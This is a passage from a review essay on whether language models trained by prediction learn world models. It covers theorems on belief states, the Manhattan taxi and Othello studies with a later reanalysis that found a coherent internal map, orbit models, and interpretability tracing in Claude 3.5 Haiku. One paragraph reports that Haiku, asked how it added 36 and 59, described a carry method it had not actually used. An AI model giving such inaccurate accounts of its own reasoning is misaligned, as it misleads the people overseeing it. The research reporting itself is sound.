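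The theorem is consistent with the fractal experiment. Shai and colleagues found that a belief state can be missing from the final layer, but their claim about transformers concerns all the layers together. They present it as a hypothesis supported by their experiments, since the proof applies to recurrent networks.

For models like GPT-3, the final vector is even more restricted. If f(x) is the final vector for a context x, and g(y) and g(z) are the model's fixed vectors for two tokens, then

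ln p(y | x) − ln p(z | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(z)).

There are usually enough tokens for these differences to span every dimension of the final vector, f(x). GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions at most. Two contexts with exactly the same next-token probabilities must then have the same final vector. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a related theorem that the final vectors of two models with identical predictions differ only by a linear map. A representation of a tree can therefore affect the final vector only as far as the tree affects the next-token probabilities. Any other information the model has about the tree must be in earlier layers or at earlier positions.

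Predicting several tokens at once doesn't guarantee a belief state either. Hu and colleagues give the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where the two letters after D are the same and the two after S are different. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is A half the time. A model that predicts each position separately can therefore treat D and S alike.

Other training objectives do guarantee a belief state, at least for an ideal model. Hu and colleagues train a model to predict the token that follows an opening passage and the token that precedes a closing one. Teoh and colleagues train a model to predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If the model does this perfectly, the current vector is enough to generate the rest of the text, because the model can produce a token from it, use both to compute the next vector, and repeat.

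The choice of objective also affects what a model learns in practice. Hu and colleagues tested models on diagrams in which several paths lead away from a central point. Each model was given the whole diagram and a goal, and had to write out the path to that goal. Ordinary next-token transformers learned to follow a path once they were on it, but chose the first step at random. The Belief State Transformer learned to solve every type of diagram tested. Ordinary transformers can represent the solution, so they failed because of how they were trained.

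### The same predictions from different networks

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks on a task with a simple world state. A walker takes 20 steps on a grid, each step up, down, left or right, and must finish at a set point. The networks read up to eight steps. To predict the rest of the walk, a network needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken. Predicting just the next step requires less information. For example, a walker that is already at the finishing point is equally likely to go in any direction, however many steps remain.

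The transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Immediately after the first attention layer, three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in their activations. Two were the walker's average movement per step in each direction, and the third was the logarithm of the number of steps. The attention heads computed the averages by giving roughly equal weight to every move so far. Later layers converted the three numbers into probabilities for the next step.

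In one version, obstacles left the walker with the same two options, up and down, at three different positions. The transformers still distinguished those positions.

Sixty recurrent networks reached the same loss and had to track the same world state. Linear probes could recover that state from their activations, but it was mixed with other information, and no separate stage of the computation handled it. Optimal prediction therefore determined what the recurrent networks had to track, but not how they organised it. A clean map inside one of the transformers would therefore depend on the transformer architecture as well as on the demands of prediction. It would also be a little surprising, because transformers are under less pressure than recurrent networks to summarise the past. The likely explanation is that attention can compute an average with little computation.

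### Almost perfect prediction

No real model predicts perfectly. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can produce such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor has to factor the number, which is thought to be infeasible for large enough numbers. The results for perfect predictors therefore matter for GPT-3 only if something similar holds for models that predict almost perfectly.

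Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can make almost identical predictions even when no linear map comes close to relating their final vectors. In their construction, each model gives nearly all the probability to one token, so swapping the vectors for the other tokens hardly changes the predictions. Nielsen and colleagues also found similar differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well. The proof applies less directly to ordinary text, where several continuations are usually plausible.

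*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that a predictor can ignore the distant past and still do nearly as well as possible on average. If the past contains I bits of information about the future, the distant past can improve predictions by at most I bits in total, which is an average of at most ε bits per token over the next I/ε tokens. A table of which token tends to follow each string of I/ε tokens therefore comes within ε bits per token of the best possible loss. For a process with 1,000 hidden states, I is at most about 10 bits, so a window of 100 tokens comes within 0.1 bits per token of the best possible loss.

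Such a table would contain no representation of the hidden state. But the data needed to build one grows exponentially with the length of the window, so nobody could build one for ordinary text with a window of 100 tokens. The proof shows that prediction doesn't strictly require a world model, but it doesn't show that a real network could predict text without one.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine the gap between perfect and nearly perfect prediction for finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello is one, since each legal move turns one board into another. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence, it has recovered the automaton, in the sense that it can generate all the valid sequences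 and no others. This is because a sequence is valid if each of its steps is valid.

Predicting nearly every step correctly can be weak evidence that a model has learned how a game works. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move for more than 99 percent of board states, even though it contains no information about the board.

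The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows how to detect a model that confuses different states. For any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, at least one sequence of moves is valid from one and invalid from the other. That sequence may be long. Suppose two boards differ only in one column, which has room for three more discs on the first board and four on the second. Dropping four discs in that column is valid only on the second board, but no single move separates the boards, so a test of the next move alone can't detect a model that confuses them. Vafa and colleagues therefore test models, including one trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, on the sequences that separate states.

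Low loss does, however, limit how well small tests can tell a model's text from real text. Cao and Vempala consider tests that examine the next k tokens. A test has an advantage of α if its probability of flagging the model's text is α higher than its probability of flagging real text. Making the model less likely to write what such a test flags would lower its average loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, and a slightly larger network can include this correction. So if enlarging a network and training it to the lowest possible loss doesn't bring that much improvement, one can conclude that no small test of k tokens has an advantage of α, without knowing what the tests are.

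For a window of 10 tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00025, while GPT-3's average loss on the Penn Treebank was about 3. Noticeable flaws in a text may therefore hardly affect the loss, as Branwen's example of Janelle and her ice cream also suggested. The theorem applies to recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for their size. These networks may take an enormous amount of time to run. Because the advantage is an average over positions, a model could also pass while failing at rare moments, such as when a column fills up.

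### Proofs about meaning

Bender and Koller claimed that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, and some researchers have tried to settle this with proofs. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests in code that had posed a problem for Bender and Koller's argument. The paper considers a learner that can find out whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

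If each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and labels each one with the first expression that equals it, so two expressions have the same label exactly when they have the same value. But if values can depend on context, as they do for variables, success may be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages in which M stands for an unknown number, possibly infinity, and programs check whether other numbers are smaller than M. However many checks come out true, the learner can't tell whether M is infinite or just larger than every number tried so far.

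This is a demanding standard, because the learner has to be right about every possible program. A learner could fail to meet it and still be right about all the programs people are likely to write. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about how the result applies to natural language.

A more hopeful result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about how people write, a perfect model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which. In the simplest case, where people choose at random among the sentences they believe, x entails y exactly when x followed by y is as probable as x followed by x.

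Suppose there are only two sentences, "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", and writers are equally likely to believe that he has one cat or two. Those who believe he has one write only "a cat", while the others write each sentence half the time. The probability of "two cats" followed by "a cat" is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and so is the probability of "two cats" twice. Because these probabilities are equal, we can infer that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The probability of "a cat" followed by "two cats" is also 1/8, but the probability of "a cat" twice is 5/8. These probabilities differ, so "John has a cat" doesn't entail "John has two cats".

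A more complicated formula works for writers who try to be informative and brief. But Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. To do better than counting, a model would have to generalise well to rare sentences.

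In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the formula detected entailment in real models well above chance on general tests, but with the signs reversed. The models gave a higher probability to sentences that followed from the preceding text, whereas the theory predicts that writers avoid such sentences. This is probably because people often repeat themselves, for instance to explain or sum up. In six collections of text, between 0.2 and 1.9 percent of sentences followed from the five before them, while the theory predicted at most about 0.001 percent. On the general tests, the formula detected entailment better in models with lower loss. The probabilities carry information about meaning, but extracting it requires a correct theory of how people write.

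Some of what people mean never reaches the text at all. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". If M is the intended meaning, U the words and C the context, the uncertainty that remains once someone has the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

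The first term is the ambiguity that even someone on the building site couldn't resolve. The second is the information the context would add. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the sum of the two terms limits how often any representation of the words can reveal the intended meaning, even with unlimited training data. For example, if a shout is equally likely to have any of four meanings, no method can recover the right one from the words alone more than a quarter of the time.

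In their model, the context includes earlier conversation, which GPT-3 can use if it is in the prompt. The limit matters most for context that nobody wrote down. It doesn't hinder prediction, because a perfect predictor of text doesn't need to distinguish two intentions that lead to the same words with the same probabilities, now and later.

### Hidden states without names

Prediction requires states defined by what text is likely to follow, and these need not be human concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove otherwise. According to its theorem, the final vectors of a next-token predictor are approximately a linear transformation of log p(c | x), the log-probabilities of combinations of human-interpretable concepts c given the text x. This would explain why researchers find concepts as directions in a model's vector space.

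But the theorem assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text, and that the next token depends on the earlier text only through them. The concepts would then have to include everything that affects the next token, even spelling and punctuation. The approximation also requires the text to leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced it. The mathematics would work equally well for variables that no person could interpret. As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, so a perfect fit to the text doesn't show that the process behind it has states that people would recognise.

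In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested what happens when text depends on a state that has no name. Jerpelea picked eight unrelated sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, preferring ones whose effects would be hard to notice, and arranged them in a ring. While the model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed it along one feature at a time, with a 5 percent chance after each token of switching to a neighbouring feature. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text.

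A linear probe on the new model identified the current state 57.7 percent of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the Gemma model and the switching rule identified it 76.2 percent of the time. The new model's average activations for the eight states also lay partly on a ring, and the true order of the states fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders. The true order did not stand out in a model trained on text where the features switched in no particular order. The new model had learned a structure that helped it predict text, although no writer had ever had the concept.

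Nobody has shown that models trained on ordinary text have belief states of this kind. Levinson (2026, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features with the right geometry and found 13 candidates, but calls the evidence preliminary. A group of features can have the right geometry even if its combined state is no more useful for prediction than the individual features.

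Shai and colleagues expect natural language to have far more hidden states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a model could only represent its beliefs in compressed form. Human concepts might be a good way to compress them, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests.

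## 2024–2026: the Manhattan taxi model and its hidden map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, where they could compare what the models had learned with a real street map. They wanted to find out whether trained networks share the weakness of the Connect 4 model, which predicts legal moves without any information about the board. They concluded that none of the models had a coherent map. Two years later, other researchers looked inside one of the models and found a coherent map there.

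### Legal turns on an impossible map

The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them, such as "N, NW, E", followed by a token that marked the end of the ride. Records of real taxi rides from 2014 supplied origins and destinations but no routes, so Vafa and colleagues generated the routes. One set of training data contained the shortest route for each ride. Another contained "noisy" shortest routes, which were the shortest after random delays slowed some streets. A third used random walks of up to 100 turns from random starting points instead of the taxi records.

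The models did well by the usual standards. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were legal from start to finish, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They kept every intersection in its true place and added an imaginary street only where a route included a turn that no real street allowed. Some of the added streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When they实 instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

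The shortest-path model also handled detours poorly. When random legal turns replaced 1 percent of its choices, it completed only 69 percent of its routes. The random-walk model handled detours much better. It completed 74 percent of its routes when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices, and 51 percent when each replacement was the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

### Two routes to the same corner

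Vafa and colleagues also designed two tests that look further ahead than the next turn.

Suppose one taxi goes east and then north, another goes north and then east, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. From there, the same sequences of turns are legal for both. In the compression test, the model continues the first route 30 times. It passes if it gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 0.01 after the second route as well. If it gives "W" a probability of 0.20 after the first route and 0.002 after the second, it fails.

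The distinction test uses routes that lead to two different corners. Suppose a taxi can go north from either corner, but can then turn west only if it started from the first. The sequence "N, W" separates the corners, although no single turn does. Recall is the share of such sequences that the model allows from the first corner and rules out from the second. Precision is the share of sequences the model treats this way that are really possible only from the first corner.

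Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello models from 2022, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones. The last column of the table shows how many routes or games were valid when random legal moves replaced 10 percent of the model's choices.

| Training data | Compression (%) | Distinction, precision (%) | Distinction, recall (%) | Valid with detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
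| Taxi, shortest paths | 10 | 35 | 20 | 8 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 5 | 37 | 24 | 3 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

In both domains, the models trained on random moves did far better than those trained on purposeful ones. The random-walk model scored badly only on compression, and that score depends heavily on the cut-off. When the cut-off is lowered from 0.01 to 0.0001, compression rises to 79 percent and both distinction scores stay at 97 percent or above. At 0.000001, compression reaches 99 percent but recall falls to 11 percent.

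A version of the tests evaluated eight language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible arrangement. The compression test checks whether a model treats two different lists of clues alike when they leave the same arrangements open. GPT-4 did so in only 21 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 33 percent, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, in 53 percent. Recall on the distinction test ranged from 18 to 57 percent. A single inconsistent answer meant failing a case on the compression test, so occasional reasoning errors could account for some of the failures.

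### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in those positions. Kepler could also predict orbits very well by treating each as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton's laws explain why planets move in ellipses, and also apply to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

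Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so the rule a model learns from them is a clue to how it has organised its inputs. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples, each pairing orbits with numbers that depended only on the planet's Newtonian state (its mass, and its position and velocity relative to the sun). They trained a separate copy of the orbit model further on each set, then had it predict the numbers for other orbits. A model that organised orbits by state should give similar numbers to planets in similar states, but the copies often gave similar numbers to planets in very different states and different numbers to planets in nearly the same state.

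The model also did badly when they trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton,

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When the answers came from a simple method that had access to the true states, the program found Newton's law all five times.

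Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks instead of one law. The evidence that it didn't apply Newton's law is good, but the evidence for separate rules is weaker. All five samples came from the same test set and the same further-trained model. If that model's answers were simply inaccurate, a program looking for formulas could easily find a different one in each sample.

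The study also tested models trained on Othello moves. When these models learned to output the whole board, they often made mistakes that left the legal next moves unchanged, which suggests that they group boards by which moves are legal. But training on moves also taught them other things about the board. After a little further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights.

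In a small experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the forces on it, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, though the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times.

### Opening the random-walk model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for each intersection. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the average nearest to the activations in layer 18. This method was right at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent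 of intersections.

That result alone would have added little, because Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the taxi's position from this model 99 percent of the time. The more important question was whether the model used that position. Suppose a taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should go north. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's intersection from the model's activations and added the direction for the intersection one block east of the destination. If the model uses these activation directions, it should now send the taxi west.

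In 200 cases like this, the model chose the move that suited the new position 93 percent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 percent of the time when the edit used a random intersection. For 94 percent of the intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could test across the city, the edit worked more than half the time.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model represented the streets between intersections. For 99.4 percent of intersections, the intersection's direction alone was enough to determine exactly which turns were legal there. To test whether the model also represented where those turns led, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6 percent of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3 percent. In another test, linear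 probes predicted where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take. They were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training.

The model also needs to track the taxi, which it does mainly by reading the recent positions it has stored. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the positions stored at earlier tokens, they could identify the taxi's current position only 14.8 percent of the time on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping just the last six positions raised this to 91.7 percent.

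A separate mechanism, which the researchers call a goal compass, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. The compass points lie on a ring, like the days of the week, so the mechanism takes up two dimensions. Setting it to a chosen direction made the taxi drive that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Removing it left more than 99 percent of moves legal, but the taxi then reached only 23 percent of distant destinations, down from 94 percent.

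### Losing the place on a good map

The directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, and 90 percent of the variation among these directions lies in 244 of the model's 1,600 dimensions. This overlap, called superposition, does little harm on familiar kinds of rides because the signal for the true intersection is strong.

The rides behind the impossible map typically had origins and destinations 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Late in such a ride, if the destination was still far off, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened sharply and activity along other intersections' directions became relatively stronger. The model could then favour a turn that was legal at one of those intersections but not where the taxi was. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the difficult ones,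 but produced 57 percent of the illegal moves.

Most such mix-ups are harmless. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often also legal at the right one. The model can then recover its position from the record of its recent positions. This explains how it could sometimes mistake its location and still make an illegal move on only 8.5 percent of the difficult rides.

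The compression test measured something other than what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 98 to 17 percent.

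They then tried to repair the model. Removing the interfering activity just before an illegal move cut the probability of making one by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of error. In a broader test, they added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The table gives the results from their own runs, in which the detours forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time.

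| Test | Original model (%) | True position reinforced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult rides with no illegal move | 91.5 | 97.3 |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| Compression | 52.4 | 69.1 |

The repair shows that the rest of the model can use the map when the position signal is strong enough. But the researchers had to supply the true position, and even then the model failed on more than a quarter of the detour rides. A weak position signal therefore explains much of the model's trouble with detours, but probably not all of it.

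### What the reanalysis changes

The reanalysis shows that an impossible map in the model's outputs doesn't imply an incoherent map inside it. The comparison with random errors had ruled out isolated mistakes, but it couldn't rule out a model that has a good map and sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly. An incoherent map would produce strange routes too, so only examining the model's internals could show which explanation was right. The same problem affects every test of GPT-3's concepts that relied on its answers.

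The model is still fragile. A wrong turn misleads someone following its directions whether the model has a bad map or reads a good one in the wrong place.

The good map also appeared only in models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues studied the other two taxi models in less depth but ran many of the same measurements. They could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the shortest-path model and 17.1 percent from the noisy one. The position edit worked in most cases for about 15 percent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17 percent in the noisy one. Yet the shortest-path model had found the shortest route 97 percent of the time, so performance was a poor guide to the quality of a model's map.

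Even this comparison depends on the method used to read the position. A trained linear probe identified the position in the shortest-path model 92.3 percent of the time, compared with only 53.9 percent for the method of averages. The model clearly contains information about where the taxi is, which may be in a form that the averages miss, as the colours of discs were in Othello-GPT. But editing the position along the probe's directions worked even less often than editing it along the averages, so nobody has shown that this model uses a map of the whole city.

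The difference seems more likely to come from the kind of routes in the training data than from the amount of data. The noisy-path model had the same architecture as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in training (8.4 billion, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion). Random walks visit every part of the city from every direction, whereas someone taking the shortest route rarely needs to know what lies down the side streets. Ordinary text may leave similar gaps, as the championship Othello games did.

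Beckmann and colleagues suggest that researchers study a model's "world modeling", which they treat as a set of separate capacities, instead of asking whether it has a world model. A taxi model has to represent the streets, track its position, rule out illegal turns and head for the destination. It can do some of these much better than others. For example, both shortest-path models have a working goal compass despite their poor maps.

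These capacities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model for 300,000 steps. After the first 3,000, they could read the exact set of legal turns from the model for 98 percent of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22 percent of the intersections. The model had apparently grouped places by which turns they allowed before it learned to tell them apart. Some of this grouping remained in the finished model, alongside an accurate map. The 2025 finding that Othello models group boards by their legal moves therefore doesn't rule out that those models also represent the board accurately.

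### Ellipses and forces

Beckmann and colleagues did not examine the orbit model. An error in the result about streets would not undermine the 2025 result about gravity, which is based on what the orbit model learned from further training rather than on a map drawn from its mistakes. In principle, though, the model could still represent forces that further training did not use.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit model represented coordinates inaccurately at its input. The model reads each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose vectors start out random, so it has to learn from the data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors accounted for only about 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a model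 can't work out gravity without accurate distances. However, the orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may well have had a better map than its token vectors.

They then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, giving the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up. What the models learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, but they don't cover enough of the curve to fit an ellipse easily.

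The models that could read more positions predicted better. In this case, training for prediction favoured Kepler's account over Newton's unless the designers restricted what the model could read. Kepler's ellipses describe orbits accurately, so a model without Newton's law can still represent something true about planets. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they have not shown that either kind of model uses the quantities the probes detected.

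### Training for a more coherent map

A different training objective might fill any gaps that predicting one token at a time leaves in a model's map. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained taxi models on the shortest paths to predict up to eight turns at once. This makes the activations for different routes more similar when the routes lead to the same future, but it can also blur differences that matter.

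A small linear model was trained on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. When it learned to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in its training data, because C and D both lead to E. In transformers trained on artificial street networks, predicting four steps ahead raised the average probability of such illegal shortcuts about sixfold, though it stayed near one in ten thousand. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model's predictions to match the activations it would have after following the true route.

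On the Manhattan data, changing the objective brought small gains, much smaller than those from changing the routes. With eight-turn prediction and this correction, compression rose from 10.8 to 14.3 percent, and the share of routes completed with 1 percent detours rose from 69.2 to 73.3 percent. But precision on the distinction test fell from 35.7 to 28.5 percent.

Teoh and colleagues applied their method, which trains a model to predict its own next final-layer vector, to random walks. Beckmann and colleagues compared the resulting model with one of the same size trained on the same walks by ordinary next-token prediction. Probes correctly identified where a turn would lead 94.8 percent of the time in Teoh's model and 81.9 percent in the ordinary one. Teoh's model also lost track of its position on fewer moves in difficult rides, 0.24 percent instead of 0.56 percent. Its behaviour improved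 much less. It completed 78.5 percent of detour rides, compared with 77.5 percent for the ordinary model, and its compression score was 56 percent, compared with 52 percent.

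## 2025–2026: which representations a model uses when it predicts

Researchers knew what a map of Manhattan should contain, so they could test whether the taxi model used its map. For ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which internal states lead from a question to its answer. Since 2025, researchers have traced some of these states and changed them to see what they do.

### From Dallas to Austin

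Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have learned only that "Austin" tends to follow text containing "capital" and "Dallas".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which representations a model uses by building a more readable copy of it. The copy replaces the feed-forward networks with 30 million features, which resemble the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It uses the original model's attention patterns and adds a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

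In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The diagram also contained a shortcut, so the model seems to have used both methods at once.

The diagram describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore had an internal state for Texas, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and used it to find the capital. The replacement features that had to be activated more strongly were for places that aren't American states, so this part of the model may be specialised for states.

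### Rhymes and opposites

The same method showed that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change at any other token had no effect. Planning also helps the model predict the next token, because the earlier words in a line depend on the word it will end with. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

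They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages, and the researchers could change each part of the task separately. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, produced a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the features that tracked the language changed the language of the answer.

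A state that works for "small", "petit" and "小" can't represent just one word. It could still represent something that texts in the three languages have in common, rather than size itself. The experiment also required unnaturally strong activation of the synonym features, about six times as high as in their original prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their diagrams cover only a small part of what the model does. The method also can't explain why attention heads attend to some tokens rather than others. In the French example, the step from "opposite" to "large" depends on which tokens the heads attend to, so the diagram misses it. The examples show that such intermediate concepts exist in a model like Haiku, but not that most of its predictions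 depend on them.

### Subtraction by many rules

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate that the sum is near 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, these give 95. When the model is asked how it got the answer, its explanation instead describes the method people write about, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

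In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found many partial rules of this kind, which they call a "bag of heuristics", in four open models, including Llama 3 and GPT-J. None of the models had extra training on arithmetic, so they are closer to GPT-3 than Haiku is.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others activate for properties such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the score of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but their effects add up.

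About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one simple rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more.

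More of the rule-following neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so its mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. Some neurons also failed to respond to numbers that fit their rule.

This result complicates Branwen's argument about addition, which compared memorising sums with learning a general method. The models did something in between, using rules that cover many sums they may never have seen but that aren't guaranteed to get a new one right.

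This finding is evidence against a single internal procedure for arithmetic, but not against representations of numbers. A neuron that responds to any subtraction with an answer between 150 and 180 represents something about the answer, and the model uses it. Partial rules can also be quite abstract. Haiku had no general method of addition, but it had a reusable rule about final digits. Its feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for adding two 9s changed the prediction to 1998.

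Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the types of rule to look for and may have missed others. The models they studied also process a number such as 226 as a single token. Children learn to do arithmetic digit by digit, and a model that processes one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently from the models in the study.

### How the J-lens works

Tracing requires a new diagram for every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which works across prompts. It finds internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

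To build the lens for one layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream there would alter the final layer's vectors at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. If hₜ is the vector at position t in the chosen layer, and zₛ is the final vector at the same or a later position s, the result is a grid of numbers

J = average of ∂zₛ/∂hₜ.

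The model's usual last step then converts the predicted change in the final vector into a change in each token's score.

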